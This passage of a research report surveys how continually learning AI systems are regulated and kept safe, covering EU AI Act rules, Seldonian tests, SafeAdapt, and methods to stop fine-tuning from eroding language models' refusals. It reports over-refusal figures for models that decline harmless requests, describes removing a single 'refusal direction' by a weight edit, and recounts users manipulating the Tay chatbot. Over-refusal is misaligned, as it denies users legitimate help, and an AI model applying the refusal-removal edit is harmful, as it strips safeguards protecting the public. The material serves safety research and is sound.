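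Accuracy figures would not reveal the problem. The share of shortlisted applicants whom recruiters invite would rise from 47.5% to 48.9%, because the tool is learning the recruiters' preference. The data are partly a product of the system, as with medical models whose advice changes the outcomes later used to judge them.

Whether an update passes therefore depends on the comparison that the vendor writes into its description. Group B's share never falls by more than 2.7 percentage points in one month, so a rule that allowed a 3-point difference from the previous version would pass every update. If the rule compared each update with the originally assessed version instead, it would reject the second retraining, when the share reaches 44.8%. Feng's Reset and Baseline policies differ in the same way, and Article 43(4) does not specify which the vendor should use.

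The vendor could also show recruiters a random sample of applications, regardless of score, and train only on decisions about that sample. Group B's share would then stay at about 47%, because the recruiters' preference would affect each model once instead of accumulating. This would stop the feedback loop but leave the original preference in place. Recruiters would also have to spend time reading applications that the tool would have filtered out.

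To measure bias, the vendor needs to know which applicants belong to which group, but data on ethnicity or health have special legal protection. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendments added, lets providers use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period has ended. Deletion may be awkward for a tool that needs checking every month, though each month's applicants could supply new data.

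### How precise must the description be?

As of December 2026, no harmonised standard or Commission guideline appears to answer this question. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May, but Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that these only cover which systems are high-risk. In June, Schnurr was still expecting guidelines on substantial modification. Guidance on monitoring plans for systems in use, which could help with measuring change, is due by September 2027.

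A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 three draft standards were available for public comment and most of the others were still in preparation. One of these drafts covers quality management, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that it requires procedures for managing changes, which inform the decision about whether a modification is substantial. The standard on conformity assessment was still a separate project.

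*AI Agents Under EU Law* also raises a harder question about systems that change without separate retraining events. An agent's behaviour may shift gradually as it stores memories, and its provider may know the limits of the shift but not its direction. It is unclear whether such a shift counts as a set of changes determined in advance. The exemption covers much of what adaptive agents do if the provider only has to foresee the limits, but very little if the provider has to foresee each change.

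*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) argues that the exemption can make a self-improving system certifiable. In the paper's example, AI agents help banks assess credit. Their language model stays frozen, but the software around it (the harness) can change itself using a fixed set of possible edits, and a fixed rule decides which to accept. The provider can therefore describe every version the system might reach, and the rule for reaching it, before deployment. This is a strong argument for such a design, but retraining the hiring tool could produce any of a practically unlimited number of weight settings, so its vendor could fix only the training procedure and the tests.

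Schnurr provides the basis for the opposite concern. He observes that providers have a "strategic choice" about how broadly to define the first assessment, because this determines who has to reassess the system later. He also acknowledges that being permissive about individual updates could hollow out the rules. As a possible backstop, he suggests periodically checking whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. His paper worries at least as much about the opposite error, in which strict rules discourage providers from improving their systems. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series, though the views are Schnurr's own.)

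The concern about loose descriptions seems stronger for hiring than for medical devices. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor, so the hiring vendor both writes the description and judges whether it is adequate. An authority can challenge this later, but by then the tool may have ranked thousands of applicants. A new assessment may be less of a burden than it sounds because, according to Schnurr, the Commission's general guide to product rules does not require a company to repeat tests on aspects that a modification did not affect.

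Even a precise description covers only the system it belongs to. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one model to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients afterwards. The monitor sets its alarm threshold using the first model's score. If the first model's provider recalibrates it under a valid advance plan, the monitor may become less reliable even though nobody has modified the monitor.

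### General-purpose models that change after release

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do not undergo a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version against which to judge a substantial modification. Chapter V of the Act instead requires providers to keep the model's technical documentation up to date. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them and reduce the risks. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model that its provider trains further, even after release, is still the same model. Another company that modifies the model can become a provider if the change is significant. The guidelines suggest treating a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

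The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is more specific about models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it must update their report to the Commission's AI Office when a change, such as further training or access to new tools, materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. Signing is voluntary, and following the code does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does.

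These rules work well for a company that releases a new version every few months, but they are harder to apply to a model whose weights change every hour in response to users. Each update might be too small to matter, even if a thousand of them together removed the model's refusals. The company could then wait until it noticed a material change or until the next six-monthly report. Alternatively, the AI Office could treat the decision to switch on continuous learning as a deliberate change that needs a full assessment beforehand. But that assessment would have to cover models that did not yet exist, and neither Chapter V nor the code appears to have an equivalent of Article 43(4) that explains how.

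## Learning algorithms that test or bound their own updates

An assessor can evaluate a model that does not exist yet by examining the procedure that will produce it. If the assessor verifies that a learning algorithm releases only updates that meet a certain condition, such as a limit on harmful errors, nobody needs to check each update for that condition. The updates can still be bad in ways the condition does not cover.

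The FDA's change plans also set a procedure, but the manufacturer's staff carry out the tests. Developers can instead build the safeguard into the learning algorithm. A Seldonian algorithm tests each update statistically before releasing it. SafeAdapt, a method from 2026, keeps a model's weights inside a region where every setting of them is provably safe for one task.

### How a Seldonian algorithm works

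An ordinary learning algorithm looks for the model with the best score on some objective. A user who wants to prevent a particular harm can subtract a penalty for it from the score, but has to guess how large the penalty should be. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), placed the requirement on the algorithm itself. They named the approach after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. In its basic form it has five steps:

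1. The user defines a measure g of the unwanted behaviour, so that a positive value is unacceptable, and chooses a tolerated probability of failure δ. For a 5% limit on harmful answers, g is the harm rate minus 0.05.
2. The algorithm splits its data in two. Thomas and colleagues used 20% for choosing a model and 80% for testing it in their regression examples.
3. Using only the first part, it picks one candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
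4. Using only the second part, it calculates an upper confidence limit for g.
5. If this limit is zero or less, it releases the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the existing model stays in use.

The data must be separate because the algorithm picks the candidate for looking good on the first part, so its results there are flattering. In symbols, the requirement is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

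where D is the data and a(D) is whatever algorithm a returns, with "no solution found" counting as acceptable. The user has to be able to recognise the harm but doesn't need to know which models cause it.

The probability comes from the data, since any particular model either breaks the limit or does not. If δ is 5% and many developers ran the algorithm on separate datasets, at most about 5% of the runs would release a model that breaks the limit. The share of released models that break it can be higher. If 90 out of 100 runs ended in "no solution found", five bad releases would be half of the ten releases. An assessor should therefore ask how often the algorithm finds no solution. The 5% applies to each run separately, so a long series of updates needs an error budget like the ones in Feng's approval policies.

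### A measured harm rate of 3% under a 5% limit

The strict version of the test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent scores within a known range. For n scores between 0 and 1,

upper limit = measured average + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With 1,000 test cases and δ = 5%, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 0.039. If an update caused harm in 3% of the test cases and the limit is 5%, adding the margin gives an upper bound of 6.9%, so the algorithm rejects the update. The update may well be acceptable, but by this calculation 1,000 cases are too few to confirm it. The algorithm would have accepted the update at a measured rate of 1.1% or less. To accept it at a measured rate of 3%, the algorithm would need about 3,750 test cases, or roughly 4,700 cases in total if it reserves 80% for testing.

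Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it must hold even when scores vary as widely as their range permits. An approximate test based on the normal distribution gives a margin of only 0.9 percentage points here, so the same update passes with an upper limit of 3.9%. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on approximations of this kind. When each case is either harmful or harmless, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 4%, so the developer can have a usable test with a strict guarantee.

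The choice matters even more for rare harms. Confirming a limit of 0.1% requires about 1.5 million harm-free cases with Hoeffding's inequality, but about 3,000 with the binomial calculation.

Thomas and colleagues found a similar gap in a simulation of predicting job applicants' ability from their CVs. The algorithm had to keep the difference in average prediction error between two groups below 0.1. With Hoeffding's inequality, it needed data from around 300,000 applicants to release a model in more than half of trials, and it never broke the limit. With Student's t-test, it needed around 10,000 and still stayed within the limit in more than 95% of trials.

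### Predicting students' grades

For a test on real data, the researchers used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to use nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's average grade, on a four-point scale, over the first three semesters of university. UMass Amherst notes that a university could use accurate predictions of this kind to filter applications.

The unwanted behaviour was a difference between the average prediction errors for men and women. A model could predict higher grades for one sex if that sex really had higher grades, but it could not systematically overestimate one and underestimate the other. The limit on this difference was 0.05 grade points, with δ = 5%. Three standard methods (linear regression, a small neural network and a random forest) overestimated men's grades relative to women's by 0.27 or 0.28 points. Three versions of the quasi-Seldonian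 algorithm kept the difference between 0.01 and 0.03 points, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

An ordinary penalty also worked when it was large enough. A weight of 1.0 reduced the difference to 0.04, but with a weight of 0.1 it was still 0.26. When the researchers added the weaker penalty to the Seldonian algorithm, the difference stayed at 0.03 because the test would have blocked a model that exceeded the limit.

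The algorithm returned a model in all 43,303 runs of this experiment. But each run left out only one student, so the runs used almost identical data and are weak evidence of how often the guarantee fails. In a more informative experiment, the researchers predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0, using five definitions of fairness and various amounts of data, with 250 random samples for each amount. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers consistently stayed below the 5% failure rate. Two existing methods for fair classification, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each exceeded it for at least one definition. Neither was designed for all five, though both often failed on small samples even with a definition they were designed for. The trade-off was that the Seldonian classifiers often returned no model on small samples.

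### Adjusting insulin doses in a simulator

People with type 1 diabetes often calculate how much insulin to inject before a meal. Thomas and colleagues used the formula

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

where CF and CR are settings for the individual patient. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, lowering CR from 10 to 8.5 raises the second term from 6 units of insulin to about 7.1. For the simulated patient in the main experiment, values of CR near 8.5 often caused low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death.

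The patient came from a metabolic simulator that the FDA accepts as a substitute for animal trials in early testing. A doctor chose a range for each setting, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and the system drew a new random pair from these ranges each day. The learning algorithm could then switch to any of 27 smaller ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. It estimated how a smaller range would perform by using the days on which the random settings had fallen inside that range.

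The constraint prohibited switches that increased a measure of how often and how severely blood sugar was low, again with δ = 5%. Since the 27 new ranges were known beforehand, the algorithm tested them all on the same data instead of setting some of the data aside. It divided the 5% by 28 to cover 27 estimates for the new ranges and one for the original.

In 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes found an acceptable change after one month of data and always did after about five months. It never increased low blood sugar when it used an approximate model of the patient to improve its estimates, and it did so in well under 5% of trials without that model. A comparison algorithm without the constraint often made low blood sugar worse when it had little data, even though its objective penalised low readings twice as heavily as high ones. The comparison algorithm became about 95%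 reliable after roughly 75 days, about when the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to make changes frequently, so the guarantee added little delay in this case.

The guarantee covered only the harm that the researchers had specified. Time spent with high blood sugar rose slightly. When the researchers constrained that time instead, the algorithm returned "no solution found" in every trial, which was correct because each of the 27 options would have either increased high blood sugar or lowered the overall score.

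The guarantee also compared each new range with the original one, which included the dangerous settings near 8.5. While the system collected data, the patient received random doses from that range without any protection from the algorithm. All of this took place in simulation, and Stanford News' *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors* reported that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on real people.

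### Keeping weights inside a certified region

A Seldonian algorithm has to collect evidence for every update. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) presents a method that instead does most of its work before the updates begin. The method is for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. An agent that is safe on one task has to adapt to a second without becoming unsafe on the first.

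The engineers first supply a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. The computer then lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe, and the safe actions there. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, these states are the squares next to a hole, and the safe moves are those that don't lead into it.

The next step is to find a box around the current weights in which the agent remains safe. If the original weights are θ₀, the box contains all weights between θ₀ − α and θ₀ + α, where α has a separate value for each weight. The method makes the box as large as it can by maximising

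log α₁ + log α₂ + … + log αₚ

which is the logarithm of the volume, up to a constant. A box that froze any weight completely would score minus infinity, so every weight keeps some freedom.

The method checks a box using interval arithmetic, replacing each weight with its permitted range and calculating the range of every output. For example, a network might have one weight for each of two actions and choose the action with the higher weight. The safe action has a weight of 3 and the unsafe one a weight of 1. If each weight can move by up to α, the safe action's weight is at worst 3 − α and the unsafe one's is 1 + α, so the network always chooses the safe action as long as α is below 1.

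When several actions are safe, the method checks their combined probability. Suppose two of the four moves on a square are safe. If together they always have more than two thirds of the probability, at least one of them has more than one third, and each unsafe move has less than one third. The most probable move is therefore safe. For m safe actions, the threshold is m/(m + 1). The condition is stricter than necessary, so some safe agents do not meet it.

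Training on the new task then proceeds normally, except that after each gradient step the algorithm moves any weight outside the box back to the nearest edge:

θ ← clip(θ, θ₀ − α, θ₀ + α)

In the small example with α = 0.9, a step that would have lowered the safe action's weight from 3 to 1.8 would stop at 2.1 instead. Restricting a flight controller's gain to an interval works the same way, but here the computer has to work out safe intervals for thousands of weights together.

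Every version of the agent during training is then safe on the original task, including versions that nobody tests. The proof assumes a finite list of states, a safe action in each state, an original agent that passes the check, and an agent that always takes its most probable action. The proof does not cover the new task. If the new task has different holes, the agent learns to avoid them only through its reward, and it may fall into some while it learns.

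### Tests on small grids

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two simple games, comparing it with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a regularisation method for limiting forgetting. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the holes move between tasks. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones.

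On a 4×4 lake, all three methods succeeded every time on the new task. When the agents went back to the old one, the SafeAdapt agent never fell into a hole, whereas only 10% of the unrestricted agents and 60% of the EWC agents stayed safe. On a series of lakes of increasing size with a diagonal layout, the share of dangerous squares in the old task on which agents still chose a safe move was:

| Lake | Unrestricted | EWC | SafeAdapt | SafeAdapt's success on the new task |
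|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 53% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 6×6 | 52% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| 8×8 | 49% | 79% | 100% | 88% |

The other two methods succeeded on the new task in every run, so the 88% is the only sign in these experiments that the box prevented an agent from learning what it needed. This evidence is weak because the drop may come from a single failed run. Each run either succeeds or fails, so ten runs cannot average 88%, but seven successes out of eight would match both the figure and its reported spread. The researchers also used the same network for every lake, and a larger one might have done better.

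In Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt did as well as unrestricted training on the new task, and the agent still avoided every poisoned apple on the old one. But the agent's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted training, because it had forgotten how to collect some of the good apples. SafeAdapt preserves safety as the engineers defined it, which doesn't guarantee that the agent will still perform the old task well.

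### Harms that are hard to measure

Both methods require someone to define the harm. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not deal with unwanted behaviour the user never considered. Blood sugar is easy to measure, but the harm from bad medical advice may appear months later or never enter the records. A Seldonian test would also go wrong in the sepsis example, where successful treatment made correct warnings look false.

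The number of cases needed grows slowly as harms are added to the list. If a user specifies 100 harms and divides the 5% equally among them, the Hoeffding margin for 1,000 cases rises from 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points, and about 2,500 cases bring it back to 3.9. It is harder to find a reliable measurement for each harm and a model that passes all the tests at once.

SafeAdapt needs more detailed knowledge because engineers have to decide which actions are unsafe in each state. They can write a general rule instead of labelling states by hand, but any mistake in the rule carries over to the proof.

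### When the environment changes

A Seldonian guarantee applies to the population from which the test data came. Suppose an update causes harm in 1% of 1,000 test cases and passes, with an upper limit of 4.9% on the harm rate. Later, 15% of users belong to a new group for whom the model is harmful 30% of the time. The overall harm rate is then 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 30%, or about 5.4%, which exceeds the limit even though the test was correct.

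A developer can extend the test to allow for some change. If at most a share η of future cases comes from a different population, and each score is at most 1, the average harm can rise by at most η, so adding η to the upper limit preserves the guarantee. Even η = 1% makes the test hard to pass. With 1,000 cases and an allowed harm rate of 5%, the measured rate would have to be below about 0.13%, which allows only one harmful case. The developer must also justify the value of η, and past data can't prove what future users will be like.

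The model itself causes some changes. Thomas and colleagues describe a service that works badly for one group, whose members then leave. The next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the service gets worse for those who remain. The researchers suggest that a user could prevent this by defining fairness over repeated interactions, but did not test the idea.

SafeAdapt handles changes in how often states occur much better, because its proof covers every listed state. If the agent starts next to a hole every time instead of rarely, it still chooses a safe move. The proof fails when an action that used to be safe becomes dangerous, for example because a new hole opens on the old lake. The engineers would then have to update the list and compute a new region, which they could do only if the current agent was already safe on the changed lake.

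Anisimov and colleagues studied one change of task and left longer sequences for later work. An agent protecting two tasks would have to stay inside the regions for both, so its room to learn could shrink with each added task. For a single protected task, developers could probably regain some room by computing a new box around the adapted agent whenever it reached the edge of the old one. Small losses of safety would not accumulate, because each box would have to meet the same fixed condition. Repeating the computation would take time, and the new box might be no larger than the old one.

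### Model size

The models in these experiments were small. The students' grades came from a linear formula with nine inputs, and the insulin algorithm chose among 27 options for two settings. SafeAdapt's network for Poisoned Apple had two hidden layers of 256 units and about 73,000 weights, and its network for Frozen Lake had fewer than 10,000 weights.

Model size is less of an obstacle for the Seldonian test because the test uses only the model's outputs. The Hoeffding margin for 1,000 cases is 0.039 regardless of how many weights the model has. Finding a candidate that is likely to pass takes more computation than ordinary training, which Thomas and colleagues call a possible concern for very large datasets. For a language model, the harder problems would be scoring harm reliably and collecting test conversations that resemble future use.

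SafeAdapt has a more basic difficulty with large networks because interval arithmetic loses track of which values depend on each other. If h lies between 1 and 3, it calculates that h − h lies between −2 and 2, although h − h is always 0. These errors grow from layer to layer, so the box that SafeAdapt can certify may become too small to learn in. More precise methods take more computation. The list of states would also be impossible to write for a chatbot. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the number of possible 100-token prompts has 470 digits. Engineers could certify a model on a sample of prompts, but the guarantee would cover only those prompts.

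## Keeping a language model's safety training intact while it learns

SafeAdapt's certified regions don't extend to chatbots, so developers of language models try to use other methods to limit how the model changes, then test whether it still refuses harmful requests. This is necessary because ordinary training can weaken refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

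Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, usually to adapt it to a particular task. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the responses. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the share of responses with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. The researchers suggest the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that learning to be helpful conflicts with learning to refuse.

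Newer models have the same problem. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained models on three tasks in a row (completing code, summarising German text and answering science questions), in all six orders. Llama-3-8B complied with 5.8% of 240 harmful requests before this training and an average of 33.5% afterwards. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 2.1% to 8.5%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two other models became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on school maths problems, though harmful data caused a larger loss.

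Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order of the tasks. Training on science questions raised the rate only to 10.4% when that task came first, but the orders that ended with science questions finished at 47.7% on average. An assessor who tested each task separately on the original model would have missed this. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) similarly concludes that developers should measure forgetting over the whole series of training stages.

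Fine-tuning also made Llama much less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. In a difficult test of such requests, it refused 72.4% before fine-tuning and 12.3% after the three tasks. Part of the loss of safety therefore seems to be a general drop in refusals, which many users would consider an improvement.

### Adding refusals to the training data

Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data can reduce the loss of safety but does not reliably prevent it. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still more than three times the rate before fine-tuning. Using 1,000 examples did not lower it further. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also reports that adding safety examples does not reliably preserve safety.

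Ruellan and Benavides-Prado got a much stronger effect by adding 500 examples to every 5,000 task examples. About two thirds were harmful requests with refusals, and the rest were harmless requests with helpful answers. Mistral then complied with only 1.0% of harmful requests, but it refused 66.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 13.0% originally.

Another method trains the model to reproduce the original model's output scores on the same 500 examples. Mistral then complied with 46.7% of harmful requests and refused 18.1% of the harmless ones. This method keeps the model close to the original, including its faults, so it makes more sense for a model that was safe to begin with. Scores on the three tasks were similar for all these methods, so a developer who checked only those scores and the harmful requests would not have noticed the increase in refusals of harmless requests.

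### Training only a small added component

One form of bounded adaptation freezes the original model and trains a small component added to it. The most common version is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA replaces it with

W + BA

where only B and A can change. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The developer then trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

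Training only a few weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used LoRA in all the experiments described above. For Llama-3-8B, each added component had roughly 14 million weights, or about 0.2% of the model. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so it can alter every entry of W, although only in a restricted pattern.

A restricted pattern can be enough to remove refusals. Earlier research found that refusal in 13 open models depended largely on a single direction in their internal activations, and that removing this direction nearly eliminated refusals. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes how researchers made the same removal permanent by editing the weights. If r is the direction, written as a column of length 1, the edit replaces W with

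W − r(rᵀW)

The subtracted part is one column times one row, so LoRA could express this change to a matrix with a single column in B and a single row in A.

The paper proposes using the same idea to repair a model, by copying the original refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights. But measuring how far this direction has moved did not distinguish safe from unsafe models on Mistral. After plain fine-tuning, the direction's similarity to the original was 0.74, where 1 means identical, and the model complied with 69.6% of harmful requests. After training with added refusals, the similarity was 0.72 and the model complied with 1.0%. An assessor therefore still has to test the model's answers.

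The main safety advantage of an added component is that a developer can remove it and restore exactly the model that testers assessed. This is no longer possible if the developer merges each component into the weights before training the next one, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did. A separate component can still weaken refusals while it is in use.

### Removing the part of an update that affects safety

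Gradient projection works on each training step. The developer estimates which direction of change in the weights would most affect safety, and removes that part of the step. Suppose a model has only two weights, the proposed update is g = (3, 4), and the protected direction is v = (1, 0). The method calculates

g − (g · v)v = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4)

The first weight stays where it is, and the second changes as the task requires.

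This protects safety only to first order, meaning that it accounts for the slope of the safety score at the current weights but not for its curvature. For example, suppose that the safety score is

S = 90 − x − 0.001y²

where x and y are the changes in the two weights since the start. At the starting point, y has no first-order effect on S, so (1, 0) is the right direction to protect. The full update would lower S by 3.016 points, and the projected one lowers it by only 0.016. But if the developer applies the same projected update 50 times, y reaches 200 and S falls by 40 points. Recalculating the protected direction before every step would keep the total loss below 0.8 points, because the method would notice that y had begun to matter.

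*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses projection to preserve a model's safety training while it learns medicine, law and programming in turn. It uses 500 safety examples to estimate which directions in the added weights matter most for safety, then removes most of the part of each task update that lies along those directions. It also penalises changes in the model's answers to these examples. After each subject, it re-estimates the directions and tests the model on 200 other harmful prompts. If the refusal rate is below 95% of the original model's, the model trains for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety and task data.

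On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary LoRA training, but only to 85.2 with SafeAnchor. SafeAnchor averaged 61.4 on the three subjects, compared with 62.7 for ordinary training. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that indirect effects on safety may still accumulate, so they added the test after each subject. The test triggered extra training in 3 of 15 cases. Its fixed comparison guards against slow decline, as in Feng's Baseline policy. But if a model refuses about 90% of 200 prompts, the measured rate is uncertain by about 4 points either way, nearly as much as the permitted decline.

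Projection after training has worked less well. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied a projection method, SafeLoRA, to their finished components. Llama's compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but its refusals of harmless ones rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Mistral became slightly less safe at the same setting, although a stricter setting helped in one test.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the reverse problem. Safety is the new task, and projection protects the model's general abilities while it learns to refuse. The results provide evidence about how projection fails, but they don't show that it preserves refusals during later training.

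Qwen2.5-7B received safety training based on pairs of better and worse answers. Its accuracy on a hard factual quiz fell from 3.33% to 1.57% without projection, but was 3.35% when the method recalculated the protected directions every five steps. When the method calculated them only once, accuracy fell to 1.50%, about as low as without projection. The scores are all low, but the pattern is what the two-weight example predicts. The choice of reference data also mattered. Accuracy was 1.94% when the method used only examples of helpfulness. By analogy, a developer who protected refusals using examples about weapons might not preserve refusals about fraud.

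### Dropping some of the training examples

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) leave the training method unchanged and select which examples the model learns from. They measure safety with a score called VISAGE. To compute it, they make random changes of various sizes to the model's weights in 100 directions, then average the percentage of the altered models' answers that are not harmful. Two models that refuse equally often can get different scores if one stops refusing after a smaller change to its weights.

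Drift after task t is the fall in this score since the start:

Δ(t) = VISAGE(θ₀) − VISAGE(θₜ)

where θ₀ is the original set of weights. The stated aim is to learn every task while keeping Δ(t) at or below a tolerance δ. This would fix both a baseline and a range of change. However, calculating the score during training is expensive, and the algorithm never checks δ. It filters the data in the hope of keeping drift small, so the tolerance is a goal and not a guarantee.

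The filter uses the length of each example's gradient, which measures how strongly that example would pull on the weights. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B, which started with a VISAGE score of 78.5 and gave harmful answers to 2.1% of test prompts, the results were:

| Examples used | VISAGE | Drift | Harmful answers |
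|---|---|---|---|
| Longest gradients | 48.8 | 29.7 | 18.4% |
| Random | 57.0 | 21.5 | 12.7% |
| Medium gradients | 65.5 | 13.0 | 5.8% |

The examples with the longest gradients mostly had answers in a format the model doesn't normally use. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the middle group, and many were classification labels or short factual answers. A model that normally writes full explanations has to change a lot to produce a single word. Bach and colleagues think that such examples pull the model back toward its state before safety training. Models trained on them produced outputs closer to those of the pretrained model, but gradient length correlated only modestly with whether the gradient pointed toward that earlier state. Answer length may also explain much of the effect, in which case dropping examples with very short answers might work nearly as well.

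The full method first drops examples whose loss is unusually high or low for their batch. It then calculates gradients for the rest and keeps the examples whose gradient lengths are closest to the median, up to a fifth of the batch. This also removes the examples with the shortest gradients. Training on those examples preserved safety even better, but task scores were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower.

The main experiments trained three models on Dolly, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. All the methods used LoRA. The table gives the share of 520 harmful prompts that each model answered harmfully, and then its average accuracy on the last three tasks. Both figures are averages over the training stages.

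| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% / 59.1% | 44.2% / 46.5% | 16.6% / 54.2% |
| Random selection | 31.1% / 58.9% | 31.9% / 46.8% | 11.8% / 55.0% |
| Penalty for changed outputs | 33.5% / 61.0% | 43.6% / 46.4% | 17.8% / 54.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% / 59.5% | 40.2% / 46.2% | 14.1% / 55.0% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% / 55.7% | 23.3% / 47.9% | 6.8% / 58.8% |
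| Gradient-based selection | 10.2% / 60.9% | 18.3% / 46.4% | 6.0% / 58.1% |

O-LoRA, which gives each task its own directions of change, is the closest competitor to gradient-based selection. The safety results varied so much between stages that its small disadvantage on Qwen3 means little. The paper also claims that EWC made Llama less safe, but EWC's rate here is lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning. EWC did worse only on a second set of harmful prompts, where its rate was 31.0%, compared with 27.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 5.0% for gradient-based selection.

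The filter reduced the damage but did not prevent all of it. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had given harmful answers to 2.1% and 3.2% of these prompts, respectively. Their averages with the filter were still five to six times as high. The order of tasks mattered again, as Llama's rate was 1.0% and 0.8% with two other orders.

The filter lowered task performance only slightly on average. Right after training on maths, Qwen3 scored 69.9% with the filter, compared with 76.6% under ordinary fine-tuning. After the two later tasks, its maths score was still 61.8% with the filter but had dropped to 40.4% without it. Training with the filter took about 1.5 times as long.

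### Hundreds of updates, live data and frontier models

None of these studies tested a protective method over hundreds of rounds of training, which a product that learned every day would go through in a year. The tests covered three subjects in a row for SafeAnchor and four datasets for Bach's filter, though each round contained many small steps (about 1,000 per task for Ruellan and Benavides-Prado). SafeAnchor kept 93.2% of the original safety score after three rounds. If every round lost the same proportion, less than 10% would be left after 100. The regular safety tests should trigger extra training long before that, but nobody has shown that this training would keep working.

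The models were also small. Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Qi and colleagues used to test added safety examples, the largest was a Qwen model with about 14 billion weights, tested in *RefusalGuard*. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado say they did not test longer series of tasks or larger models. They also used a fixed set of harmful requests, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the updated model. AI companies may have done larger tests without publishing them.

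All the training data came from existing datasets, not live users. Live data could be a particular problem for Bach's filter. An example has a long gradient when the model's answer is far from the one it is supposed to learn, so the filter might discard a user's correction of a serious mistake. The filter also ignores an example's content, so it could accept a conversation that teaches the model to comply with a harmful request, as long as the gradient was of medium length.

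## Updates trained on user feedback: GPT-4o and Cursor's Composer

In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old woman. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, Tay used people's replies to refine its conversational model, apparently without anyone checking the changes before they reached the next user. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Hostile users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours (International Business Times, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). The company's head of research apologised two days after the launch (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

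OpenAI and Cursor have more recently trained models on feedback from users who mostly just wanted help. Both companies use a staged update pipeline, in which a new version must pass tests, and sometimes a trial with a few users, before everyone gets it.

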